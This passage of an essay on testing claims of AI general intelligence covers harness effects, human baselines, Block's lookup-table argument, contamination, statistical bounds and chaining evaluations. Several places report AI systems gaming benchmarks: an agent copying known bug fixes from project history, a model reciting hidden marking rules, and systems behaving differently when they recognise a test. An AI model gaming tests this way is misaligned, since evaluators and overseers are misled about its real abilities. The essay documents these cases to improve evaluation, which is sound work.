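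By November, the best scores were close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't name the harness, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored its 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43 per cent thus reflects both a better model and a better setup, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without running GPT-5.5 again. The setup doesn't explain the whole rise, since Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5 per cent after ARC Prize had reworded the instructions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent as late as October.

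Several kinds of follow-up run can help to separate a weak model from a bad setup:

- Repair the suspected fault and give the same model fresh tasks of the same difficulty. It is best to change one thing at a time. OpenAI's overall figures for Sol combine the effects of two changes.
- Explain the rules to the model and keep everything else the same. If it still can't play, the trouble may be with the format or with carrying out a plan. If it now plays well, it probably had trouble working out the rules.
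- Try another model in the same setup. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, so the games were not impossible under ARC Prize's conditions. This doesn't clear the setup for every model, however. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's already had.
- Let the model continue past the cut-off. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This hardly affects the score, since such a slow success would earn at most 4 per cent for the level, but it can hide the fact that the model would have got there.

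Testers need a rule for scoring technical failures. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks a model didn't finish as wrong, but in June ARC Prize left out a score for Opus 4.8 on the older ARC-AGI-2 because the connection to the model kept timing out. Leaving it out seems right for anyone who wants to know what the model can do, though a customer who needs a reliable service might prefer to count the timeouts. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use, which could raise or lower its score.

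### Comparing the system with people

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It didn't select them for skill at puzzles or try to get a representative sample of the wider population. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions that paid about $130, plus $5 for each game completed. Participants had one attempt at each game and, like the models, were not told the rules.

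Some of the conditions favoured the machine. A model has no time limit for reasoning between moves, because only moves count, whereas staff asked people to finish up after 20 minutes. People also had little reason to persist with a hard game, since they received $5 for each game they completed and could earn more by moving on to the next. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games in this way, but others may have given up on games they could have completed.

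People could remember what they had been thinking, which is a good argument for comparing them with Astra in the Provider Adapter. They had no notepad and couldn't write programs. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built tools such as a maze solver. As ARC Prize acknowledges, people had nothing like this, so those results aren't a like-for-like comparison.

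The choice of statistic can matter as much as the conditions. These figures all describe the same group of testers:

| Human standard | What it means |
|---|---|
| Pooled best | The fewest actions anyone took on each level, even if no single person played that well throughout |
| Second-best player on each level | ARC Prize's original baseline, which it dropped because one lucky choice could decide it |
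| Median of those who completed the level | The current baseline, which defines a score of 100 per cent |
| Average tester | About 48 per cent on the public games, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Attempts that completed the whole game | 145 of 342 on the public games, or 42 per cent |

momom2, a pseudonymous critic, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and less than 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted. That is too harsh, since people did complete games on which the models got almost nowhere, but most human attempts on the public games failed.

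The choice of standard matters a lot for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score of 38.3 per cent is far below 100 but only about 10 points below the average tester's 48. It matters much less for Astra. With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

A tester has to count the people who failed as well when a claim is about the median adult, like the one about Larch. Only two of the 12 people who tried one of the public games completed it, so the median player didn't finish, and a system could match the median without finishing either.

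## Ruling out success without general intelligence

Suppose Larch passes its test under fair conditions. By Bayes' rule, the less likely a system without general intelligence was to pass, the stronger the evidence that Larch has it. The tester can therefore strengthen the evidence by ruling out other ways Larch might have passed. For each one, the tester has to find something that a generally intelligent system would do but a system passing in that way would not.

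### A machine that stores every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers with unlimited time who list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They keep only those that read as conversations in which one side's replies make sense, and store them in a machine. To keep the replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on.

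Block describes a machine that has a sensible recorded reply to anything anyone could type in an hour. He says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. No question asked within the hour could reveal this. The machine would fail only in a conversation longer than the programmers had prepared for.

Block mentions a rough estimate that the list would contain 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber uses the list's length to defend the Turing test, by calculating how long a conversation has to be before no physically possible machine could hold the list.

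He first estimates how much information the universe could store. Physics suggests that nothing smaller than about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres across could hold a bit, which allows 10<sup>105</sup> bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of less than 10<sup>79</sup> cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10<sup>184</sup> bits. Shieber raises this to 10<sup>200</sup> to be safe. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of things an interrogator might have typed. The number of possibilities therefore exceeds the storage capacity of the universe after about

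$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 670 \text{ characters}$$

That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. The result hardly depends on the physics. If the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the conversation would need to be only about 800 words long. Preparing for only half of the possible conversations would not help the programmers much either, because the machine would run out of space one character later.

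An interrogator can try only a few conversations, and the machine might have stored those. Shieber responds that if a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling more than 75 of 100 random ones is less than one in 500. Its chance of handling more than 750 of 1,000 is less than one in 10<sup>27</sup>.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 10<sup>13</sup> bits. A complete table of conversations that size would cover only about the first 44 characters, so a model that can talk sensibly for an hour about any topic an interrogator chooses can't simply be looking up complete conversations. But this calculation rules out only a complete table. Block suggests that a smaller store of conversations, combined with keyword tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well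 as most people. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection, and accepts that some other argument might show that passing the test is not enough.

In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that the size of the table doesn't matter, because the example was meant to show that intelligence is more than producing the right outputs, and for that purpose the machine only has to be conceivable. Block makes the same reply. Maudlin adds that once we accept the conceptual point, it is an open question how large an unintelligent system would have to be, and that language models show it can be much smaller than the universe.

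Maudlin is right about the concept, and Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable. But a tester wants to know which systems that someone could have built would give these answers, and nobody could have built a table larger than the universe. Maudlin's remark about language models also assumes that they are unintelligent, when the tester is trying to find out whether they are.

### Test questions in the training data

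Nobody can store a reply to every possible question, but a model's training data can easily include the few hundred questions in a benchmark. Researchers call this contamination, and they also use the term when the data includes close variants of the questions. It often happens by accident, because people copy and discuss benchmarks online. Developers can search the data for the questions, but this isn't very reliable. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, notes that OpenAI's search of GPT-4's training data looked for matching text, so it could miss questions that were very similar but not identical.

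Some models reproduce test questions they have memorised. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. It reproduced 96 per cent of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, including one where the original misspelt "example" as "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent.

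The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. But a model that recites nothing may still have benefited from training on questions it can't recite.

Testers can also change the questions and see whether the score falls. Suppose a benchmark asks how fast a train is going if it covers 120 kilometres in two hours, and a system has memorised the answer, 60 kilometres an hour.

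| Type of question | Example | Remaining worry |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | What average speed takes a train 120 km in two hours? | The system may recognise the question and recall "60" |
| Renumbered | A train covers 150 km in three hours. How fast is it going? | The system may know a method for this one type of problem |
| Newly written | A different problem about speed, written after the system's training ended | It may closely resemble older problems |
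| Private | A problem that the tester has never published | The developer may have trained the system on similar problems |

Renumbering is the best way to catch a memorised answer, because the system will either give the old answer or have to work out the new one. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used this method on reading comprehension. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions on each. They then made ten versions of every passage with invented people, places, dates and numbers. The new details had to be consistent, so if a passage mentioned fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

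A model that relied only on the passage should do equally well on the real and invented versions. All nine models did worse on the invented ones when the questions required reasoning and the answer depended on the changed details. The largest drop for any kind of question was 15.7 percentage points, for the small model OLMo-3 7B Instruct. The score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest commercial model in the study, fell only from 95.67 to 92.30 per cent.

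When the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer. So they don't seem to have been reciting stored answers, even though familiar material helped them. Familiar material might help people too, since invented names could be harder to keep track of, but the study didn't compare the models with people. For Sonnet, at least, familiarity explains very little of the score.

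Rewording can have a larger effect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models lost an average of 7.0 points when 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, were reworded to refer to things indirectly. In law and ethics they lost 19.8 points. Some of this drop may be because indirect questions are harder to understand. Testers could check this by giving both versions to people who had seen neither.

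A tester can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on problems written before and after its training cutoff. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did much better on coding problems published before its 2021 cutoff than on later ones. If the later problems are no harder, a drop like this is good evidence that the model saw earlier problems in training.

### Answers found during the test

Even a system that has never seen the questions may be able to get the answers from someone else during the test. Block describes Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius because he copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Shieber gives a six-line program that would do the same with two Turing tests by sending each judge's messages to the other. Anyone could expose Jones or the program by allowing only one opponent or judge at a time.

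AI agents with internet access can do something similar. On SWE-bench Pro, they have to fix real software bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the solution may be on the web or in the project's history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by the coding company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor hid the project's history and restricted internet access.

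Looking things up isn't always a fault. The claim about Larch allows it a web browser, and a person preparing a tax return would also check the current rules. But copying an existing fix is weak evidence that a system can repair a bug nobody has fixed. A tester interested in that ability should either block access to existing fixes or use unfixed bugs.

### Cues and training for the benchmark

A question can also contain unintended clues to its answer. Mitchell describes a system that identified malignant skin tumours partly by whether the photograph included a ruler, because photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one. Another system reached human level on a reasoning benchmark by relying on words, such as "not", that were more common in correct answers.

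Testers can check for such a cue by removing it or putting it in the wrong place. A system that understands tumours should do just as well if every photograph has a ruler. In a multiple-choice test, testers can also hide the question and show only the options. If there are four options and the system still picks the right one much more than a quarter of the time, it is using something other than the question. That could be a cue or a memorised answer, and testing the system with new options would help to show which.

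Flaws in questions can lower a score as well as raise it. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses language models to look for contamination, shortcuts and bad writing in multiple-choice benchmarks. Models tended to do better on contaminated questions and worse on those with two or more writing errors. A tester who removes only the flaws that help the system will therefore underestimate the system.

Developers can also train a system on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions. Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence* describes how this happened with GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018. Systems soon exceeded human scores, partly because researchers were teaching to the test, and the same thing happened with GLUE's harder successor, SuperGLUE.

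Training of this kind is not necessarily cheating, since people practise for examinations too. The tester needs to know how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks that need the same ability. As with Goodman's emeralds, the tester can't learn this from more questions of the same form, even private ones, and has to change the task itself.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of such an experiment. Lo and Lo had changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks, and had updated the solutions and tests to match. One type of change was to require lower-case filenames. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate was 83.8 per cent on the original tasks and 68.0 per cent on the modified ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent.

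Both models kept about four-fifths of their original success rate, so familiarity with the exact tasks can't be the main explanation for their success. It may not account for the whole drop either, because some of the modified tasks could be harder. Comparing how programmers who had seen neither set do on each would help to show whether the modified tasks are harder.

The evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro had encountered parts of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, was more direct. One of its tasks is to harmonise a tune in four parts in the style of Bach. Asked to list the task's instructions, the model included the lowest and highest notes allowed for each voice, which were in the hidden marking rules but not in the instructions. A musician might guess the usual range of each voice, so this example alone isn't conclusive. But the model apparently stated hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared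 with 6 of 66 for its predecessor. In an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, the model kept following a hidden rule even after they changed the task to contradict it. A system that was just good at guessing what examiners want would have followed the new instructions.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. These results are especially useful for ruling out stored answers, because a system can't memorise or look up an answer that doesn't exist yet.

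One was the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the rotation keeps part of space within itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator, a kind of transformation, does something similar in a particular sort of space with infinitely many dimensions. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper proving that the answer is no, by constructing an operator that keeps no part of the space within itself, apart from trivial cases. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

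Another concerned multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes about $n^3$ steps for two grids with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Over several decades, mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November, which shows that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. A system that repeated what experts had written would probably have said 2.

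These successes were part of a wave of AI results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during this wave, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Most of the AI results were not counterexamples, so they can't be explained mainly by skill at searching for those, which is fairly narrow. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

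Somebody may already have solved an obscure problem in a paper that everyone forgot. This is very unlikely for problems that experts had worked on for decades, and it could not plausibly explain the whole wave of results. The systems had certainly learnt methods from published mathematics, as mathematicians do, but combining known methods to prove something new is different from retrieving a stored solution.

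Companies tend to announce their successes but not how many attempts failed, so we can't tell from these results how often the systems succeed. But blind trial and error can't explain the successes. Five pages contain roughly 10,000 characters, and by the estimate Shieber uses, there are about 2<sup>10,000</sup> plausible texts of that length. A system could never find a proof among them without some way of telling which ideas were promising.

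A system that was brilliant at mathematics and poor at everything else could have produced the same proofs, so the results are only weak evidence of general intelligence. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because its problems are stated precisely and a computer can check a formal proof. Developers can therefore train a model on huge numbers of attempts, with reliable feedback on which ones succeeded. Nobody can check in the same way whether a manager handled a complaint well or a novel is worth reading.

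Different companies' systems also solved different problems, and the model that found the counterexample for Anthropic was internal. Anyone who uses these proofs as evidence that a particular product is generally intelligent has to show that the product could have found them, and then test it on work unrelated to mathematics.

### Looking inside the system

Changing the questions isn't always enough to separate two explanations. In one false-belief task, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. A model has to say what she believes is in the bag. If it answers "chocolate", it may be keeping track of what Sam knows, or it may have learnt that the label is usually the answer in stories like this. A tester can make the bag transparent, so that Sam can see the popcorn and a model relying on the label will get the answer wrong.

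Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard false-belief tasks but much worse after small changes to the stories. They argue that even a model that coped with the changes might have learnt a larger collection of patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about what people believe. They conclude that researchers need to study how models produce their answers as well as the answers themselves.

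One method is to train a second program to read information from a model's internal activity. If the program succeeds, that shows the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond understood it.

A better method is to change the model's internal activity and see how its answer changes. If researchers find a pattern that seems to represent Sam's belief, they could replace it with the corresponding pattern from a story in which she looks inside the bag. If the model then answers that she believes the bag contains popcorn, and its answers about everything else stay the same, that is strong evidence that it tracks her belief and uses it to answer.

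Research of this kind has already weakened the comparison with Block's machine. Millière and Buckner test the default hypothesis that a language model merely looks up replies, and argue that models do more because they can combine patterns from their training to produce something new. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that discoveries about models' internal workings make the comparison "increasingly untenable", while accepting that models also use many shallow shortcuts.

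In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Millière argues that demonstrating intelligence requires uncovering these mechanisms instead of chasing high scores. In a *Nature* commentary quoted by Daily Nous, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors say that uncovering them is unnecessary. Like Moor, they point out that we judge other people's intelligence without looking inside their heads, and they want the same standard for machines. Maudlin objects that knowing someone has a human brain is relevant evidence.

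Chen and his co-authors are right that behaviour can be good evidence on its own. But testers have to rule out rival explanations for an AI system's success, whereas with people we can usually dismiss them without any tests, because nobody has memorised a large part of the internet. Testers can do much of this by using changed, new and unsolved problems. Evidence about mechanisms is most useful for the explanations that remain.

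Such evidence is limited, because the experiment with Sam's bag would show only how a model handles one kind of question, and a claim of general intelligence covers a great many kinds. It is also unclear which mechanisms count as intelligent. Block says that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He says that his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of information processing, but admits that he can't say much about what that richness is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes even his starting point, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not its inner processes.

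Researchers also need access to a model's internal activity to change it, but the public can use GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 only through the companies' own services. Most outside testers therefore have to judge these models by their behaviour.

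## Working out how far a result extends beyond the tested cases

Suppose the tester has ruled out leaked questions, copied answers and the other rival explanations, and accepts that Larch completed 183 of its 200 tasks through its own ability. People will want to use that score to predict how Larch will do on other occasions. Reynolds calls this kind of inference a projection, meaning one that goes from observed cases to specified cases that nobody has observed. People often run five projections together:

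| From Larch's score to | Example | What a tester would need to sample |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks of the same kind | Another 200 tasks from the same list | Tasks drawn at random from the list |
| New kinds of task | Negotiating a lease, if the list has no negotiations | Whole kinds of task that the first test left out |
| A product built on Larch | An accounting app | The complete app, working on customers' accounts |
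| Later versions | Larch 2.2 | Larch 2.2 |
| Use with human review | Tax returns that an accountant checks | The returns before and after the accountant's check |

A tester can have excellent evidence for one of these projections and almost none for another.

### More tasks of the same kind

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two things that people call accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. This is less certain, because a different selection of questions might have been easier or harder. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark while it remains uncertain which is better at that kind of question.

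Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to measure this uncertainty. If a system gets a share $\bar{s}$ of $n$ independently drawn questions right, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true success rate about 95 per cent of the time. Larch's score of 91.5 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so the range is roughly 87.6 to 95.4 per cent. Because this range includes rates below 90 per cent, the score doesn't show whether Larch can do at least 90 per cent of the tasks, as claimed. Reaching the pass mark of 170 doesn't show this either, since a system that falls a little short of the claim will often reach it too.

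The formula breaks down for a perfect score, because it gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty at all. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well only for large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For a perfect score there is a simple exact method. If a system fails a share $p$ of all tasks, its chance of getting through $n$ random tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which that chance is still at least 5 per cent is

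$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. For 200 tasks without a failure, it is 1.5 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use the $3/n$ version for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a rate of nearly 5 per cent.

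Averaging or adding such bounds is a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this makes the result even more pessimistic. If Larch completed all 20 tasks in each of ten equally common groups, the bound for each group would be about 14 per cent. Their average would also be about 14 per cent, but the bound on the overall failure rate, calculated from all 200 tasks together, would be 1.5 per cent.

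### Repeated runs and related questions

Running Larch five times on each of the 200 tasks gives 1,000 results but still covers only 200 tasks. Repeating them can't reveal a weakness that shows up only in other tasks, so even with no failures, the tester can't justify putting 1,000 into the formula to get a bound of 0.3 per cent.

Miller explains what repetition can do by dividing the uncertainty into two parts:

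$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated success rate, $n$ the number of questions and $K$ the number of runs on each. $\text{Var}(x)$ is how much the system's chance of success varies from one question to another, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is how much its results vary, on average, between runs of the same question. More runs per question reduce only the contribution of $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$. In Miller's example, where chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each question twice instead of once reduces the total variance by a third, running it four times reduces it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

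Tests differ in how much results vary between questions and how much they vary between repeated runs of the same question. NIST compared two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on each. Their results on the table questions varied less between runs of the same question, but more from one question to the next, than their results on the argument questions. Extra questions would therefore improve the estimate more for the table set, and extra runs would improve it more for the argument set.

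Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was about three times as large as under the simple formula, which treats the questions as unrelated. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones.

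### Ten domains out of ten

A claim of general intelligence covers many domains, such as law, cookery and mathematics, so the number of domains sampled also matters. Suppose the tester draws ten domains at random and Larch passes in all of them. With $n = 10$, the upper bound on the share of domains in which Larch would fail is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or 25.9 per cent. Larch could fail in almost 26 per cent of all domains and still have a 5 per cent chance of this perfect record. Setting 2,000 tasks in each domain instead of 20 would make the ten verdicts more reliable but would not lower the bound, which depends on the number of domains. The tester would need 29 domains without a failure to bring the bound below 10 per cent, and 59 to bring it below 5 per cent.

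Even these figures are too favourable, because nobody draws domains at random. The result also depends on how one divides the domains, since law could be one or twenty. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the American labour market. The benchmarks concentrated heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 per cent of employment. By their estimate, 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work is digital, yet only 1.4 per cent of the benchmark examples concerned management and 0.3 per cent law.

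Wang and colleagues think that benchmark makers prefer domains where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check. Such domains, including mathematics, are also well suited to training, so success in them probably overstates how well a system would do elsewhere. Adding more tasks wouldn't correct this bias if testers chose them in the same way.

### New kinds of task

A tester who can't sample every kind of task can try to predict an AI system's results on new kinds from what those tasks demand. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the high jump. Knowing that an athlete has cleared the bar in 85 per cent of her attempts doesn't help us much to predict her next jump, but if we know that she can clear two metres and no more, we can predict that she will fail at three.

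Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried this approach with 15 language models. They had a model rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales, including how much logical reasoning and specialist knowledge each question required. For each of the 15, they then trained a program to predict from these ratings which questions the model would get right. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

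| Questions to predict | Average result |
|---|---|
| New questions from tasks used in training the program | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of the training | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 |

Prediction therefore works for unfamiliar material, but it gets worse as the material becomes less familiar. Predictions for new benchmarks worsened most for models that reason at length before answering, as the leading models now do. Zhou and colleagues expect predictions to improve if the training questions cover more combinations of demands. But their new benchmarks were still sets of written questions, which differ from one another much less than they differ from a week's work in an office.

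Prunty and colleagues applied the method to jobs by asking 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. The answers show the relative importance of each ability but not the level a task requires, so they can't show whether a system would reach that level. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the results to decide where to try a system out, but say the results don't replace a trial.

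### Products and later versions

A model's score may not carry over to a product that contains it. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its work had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the models had not changed, but Anthropic had made three changes to the product around them. One was an instruction to write less, which hurt code quality in combination with other changes to the instructions. Anthropic reported that its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Test results for the models from February would have been misleading about the product in April, even though they were still accurate for the models.

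When the model itself changes, a tester may be reassured to find that the average score has stayed the same. But suppose the makers of Larch release version 2.2, and the tester runs both versions many times on four tasks:

| Task | Success rate, Larch 2.1 | Success rate, Larch 2.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a journey | 60% | 90% | +30 |
| Preparing a tax return | 90% | 60% | −30 |
| Learning a card game | 70% | 90% | +20 |
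| Checking a contract | 90% | 70% | −20 |
| **Average** | **77.5%** | **77.5%** | **0** |

The average score hasn't changed, but the score on a typical task has changed by 25 points, and Larch is now less useful to an accountant who relied on it. A tester should therefore report both the change in the average score and the average size of the changes on individual tasks, ignoring their direction.

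Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found the same pattern in real models when they put a long string of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-4.1's average on the MMLU-Pro benchmark stayed at 78 per cent. After a correction for chance variation, its success rate on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points, and on the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by an average of 19.7 points. The questions affected differed from model to model, so testers can't use one model's results to predict which questions will be affected in another.

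Measuring changes isn't enough either. Reynolds points out that a task both versions nearly always fail shows no change, however serious the failure is.

### When two sound results don't combine

Companies often answer doubts about a system by saying that a person will check its work. They may have one study of the system and another of the checking, and combine the two. Reynolds argues that this can go wrong even when both studies are sound:

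$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, and "Warr" means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its intended use. The formula means that good evidence for each inference separately doesn't amount to good evidence for the two in succession.

In one of Reynolds's examples, a model correctly answers 90 per cent of legal questions that come with all the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for cases itself. These results don't show that the reviewed drafts will be reliable, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If 20 per cent of the product's drafts omit a case that the courts must follow, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final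 documents will be seriously defective.

Reynolds proposes to check each join between two studies by comparing five fields:

- **Object:** the system or procedure under test, such as a model, a product or a product plus a reviewer
- **Population:** the rule that determines which cases count
- **Conditions:** the instructions, tools and settings
- **Outcome:** what the evaluators measured
- **Period:** the version and the dates that the result covers

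When the conclusion of one inference doesn't match the starting point of the next, someone has to supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter. In the example, the two studies differ in object, population and outcome, although a summary might describe both as about "legal work".

Two inferences can also fail to combine when all five fields match. Suppose reviewers check 100 drafts from each of two systems. System A, which has the higher benchmark score, produces 10 defective drafts, most of which overlook a case. System B produces 50, all with invented citations. The reviewers catch 4 of A's defective drafts and all 50 of B's, or 90 per cent overall. Someone who knew only A's 10 defects and the 90 per cent average would predict that one of A's defective drafts gets through, but six do. The average is misleading because the reviewers are much better at catching invented citations than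 overlooked cases. Separate catch rates for each system would have revealed the difference.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, instead multiplies the proportions of validity that remain after each stage of an evaluation. If an evaluation loses 30 per cent of its validity when someone writes the tasks, 20 per cent when a program simulates the users and 25 per cent in the marking, at most 42 per cent remains. Caban presents this as a rough guide, not a theorem. It is a useful reminder that losses accumulate, but multiplying doesn't help when the percentages measure different things. In the example of the overlooked cases, 90 per cent times 99 per cent is 89 per cent, yet no more than 80 per cent of the documents are free of serious defects.

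### A law firm's test

Reynolds works through a longer example with invented results. A law firm in Ontario is considering a product that searches the firm's database and drafts one-page memos, which a lawyer then checks line by line. The firm wants to use it for employment law questions about whether a dismissal clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee should get. The developer reports that the underlying model scores highly in legal reasoning.

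The firm runs its own test instead of relying on that score. It takes 200 past requests of each kind, one from each client's file, and keeps them separate from the files it used to set up the product. Before seeing any memos, two lawyers list the cases and statutes that each memo must cite. The product drafts every memo twice, once normally and once with irrelevant but similar-looking cases near the top of its search results. A memo is defective if it omits anything on the lawyers' list, or if it has a citation that nobody can trace or that doesn't support its point.

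The firm will tolerate defects in up to 3 per cent of memos after review, and it sets its decision rule in advance. A use counts as supported if the 95 per cent upper bound on the defect rate is below 3 per cent and no final memo contains an untraceable citation. It counts as defeated if the lower bound is above 3 per cent or any final memo contains such a citation. Otherwise, the question remains unresolved.

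| Type of request | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | 95% bound on the final defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause, normal search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Dismissal clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
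| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |
| Any request, later version of the product | Not tested | Not tested | None | Unresolved |

The unresolved use had only one more defect than the supported one, but "unresolved" means only that the firm needs more evidence. Another eight memos without a defect would have brought the bound just below 3 per cent. The firm would have to decide on the larger sample beforehand, because anyone who keeps adding cases until the bound looks good enough will sometimes approve a product that isn't good enough. Reynolds also notes that if the same lawyers review many memos, the results aren't fully independent and a real study would need a different calculation.

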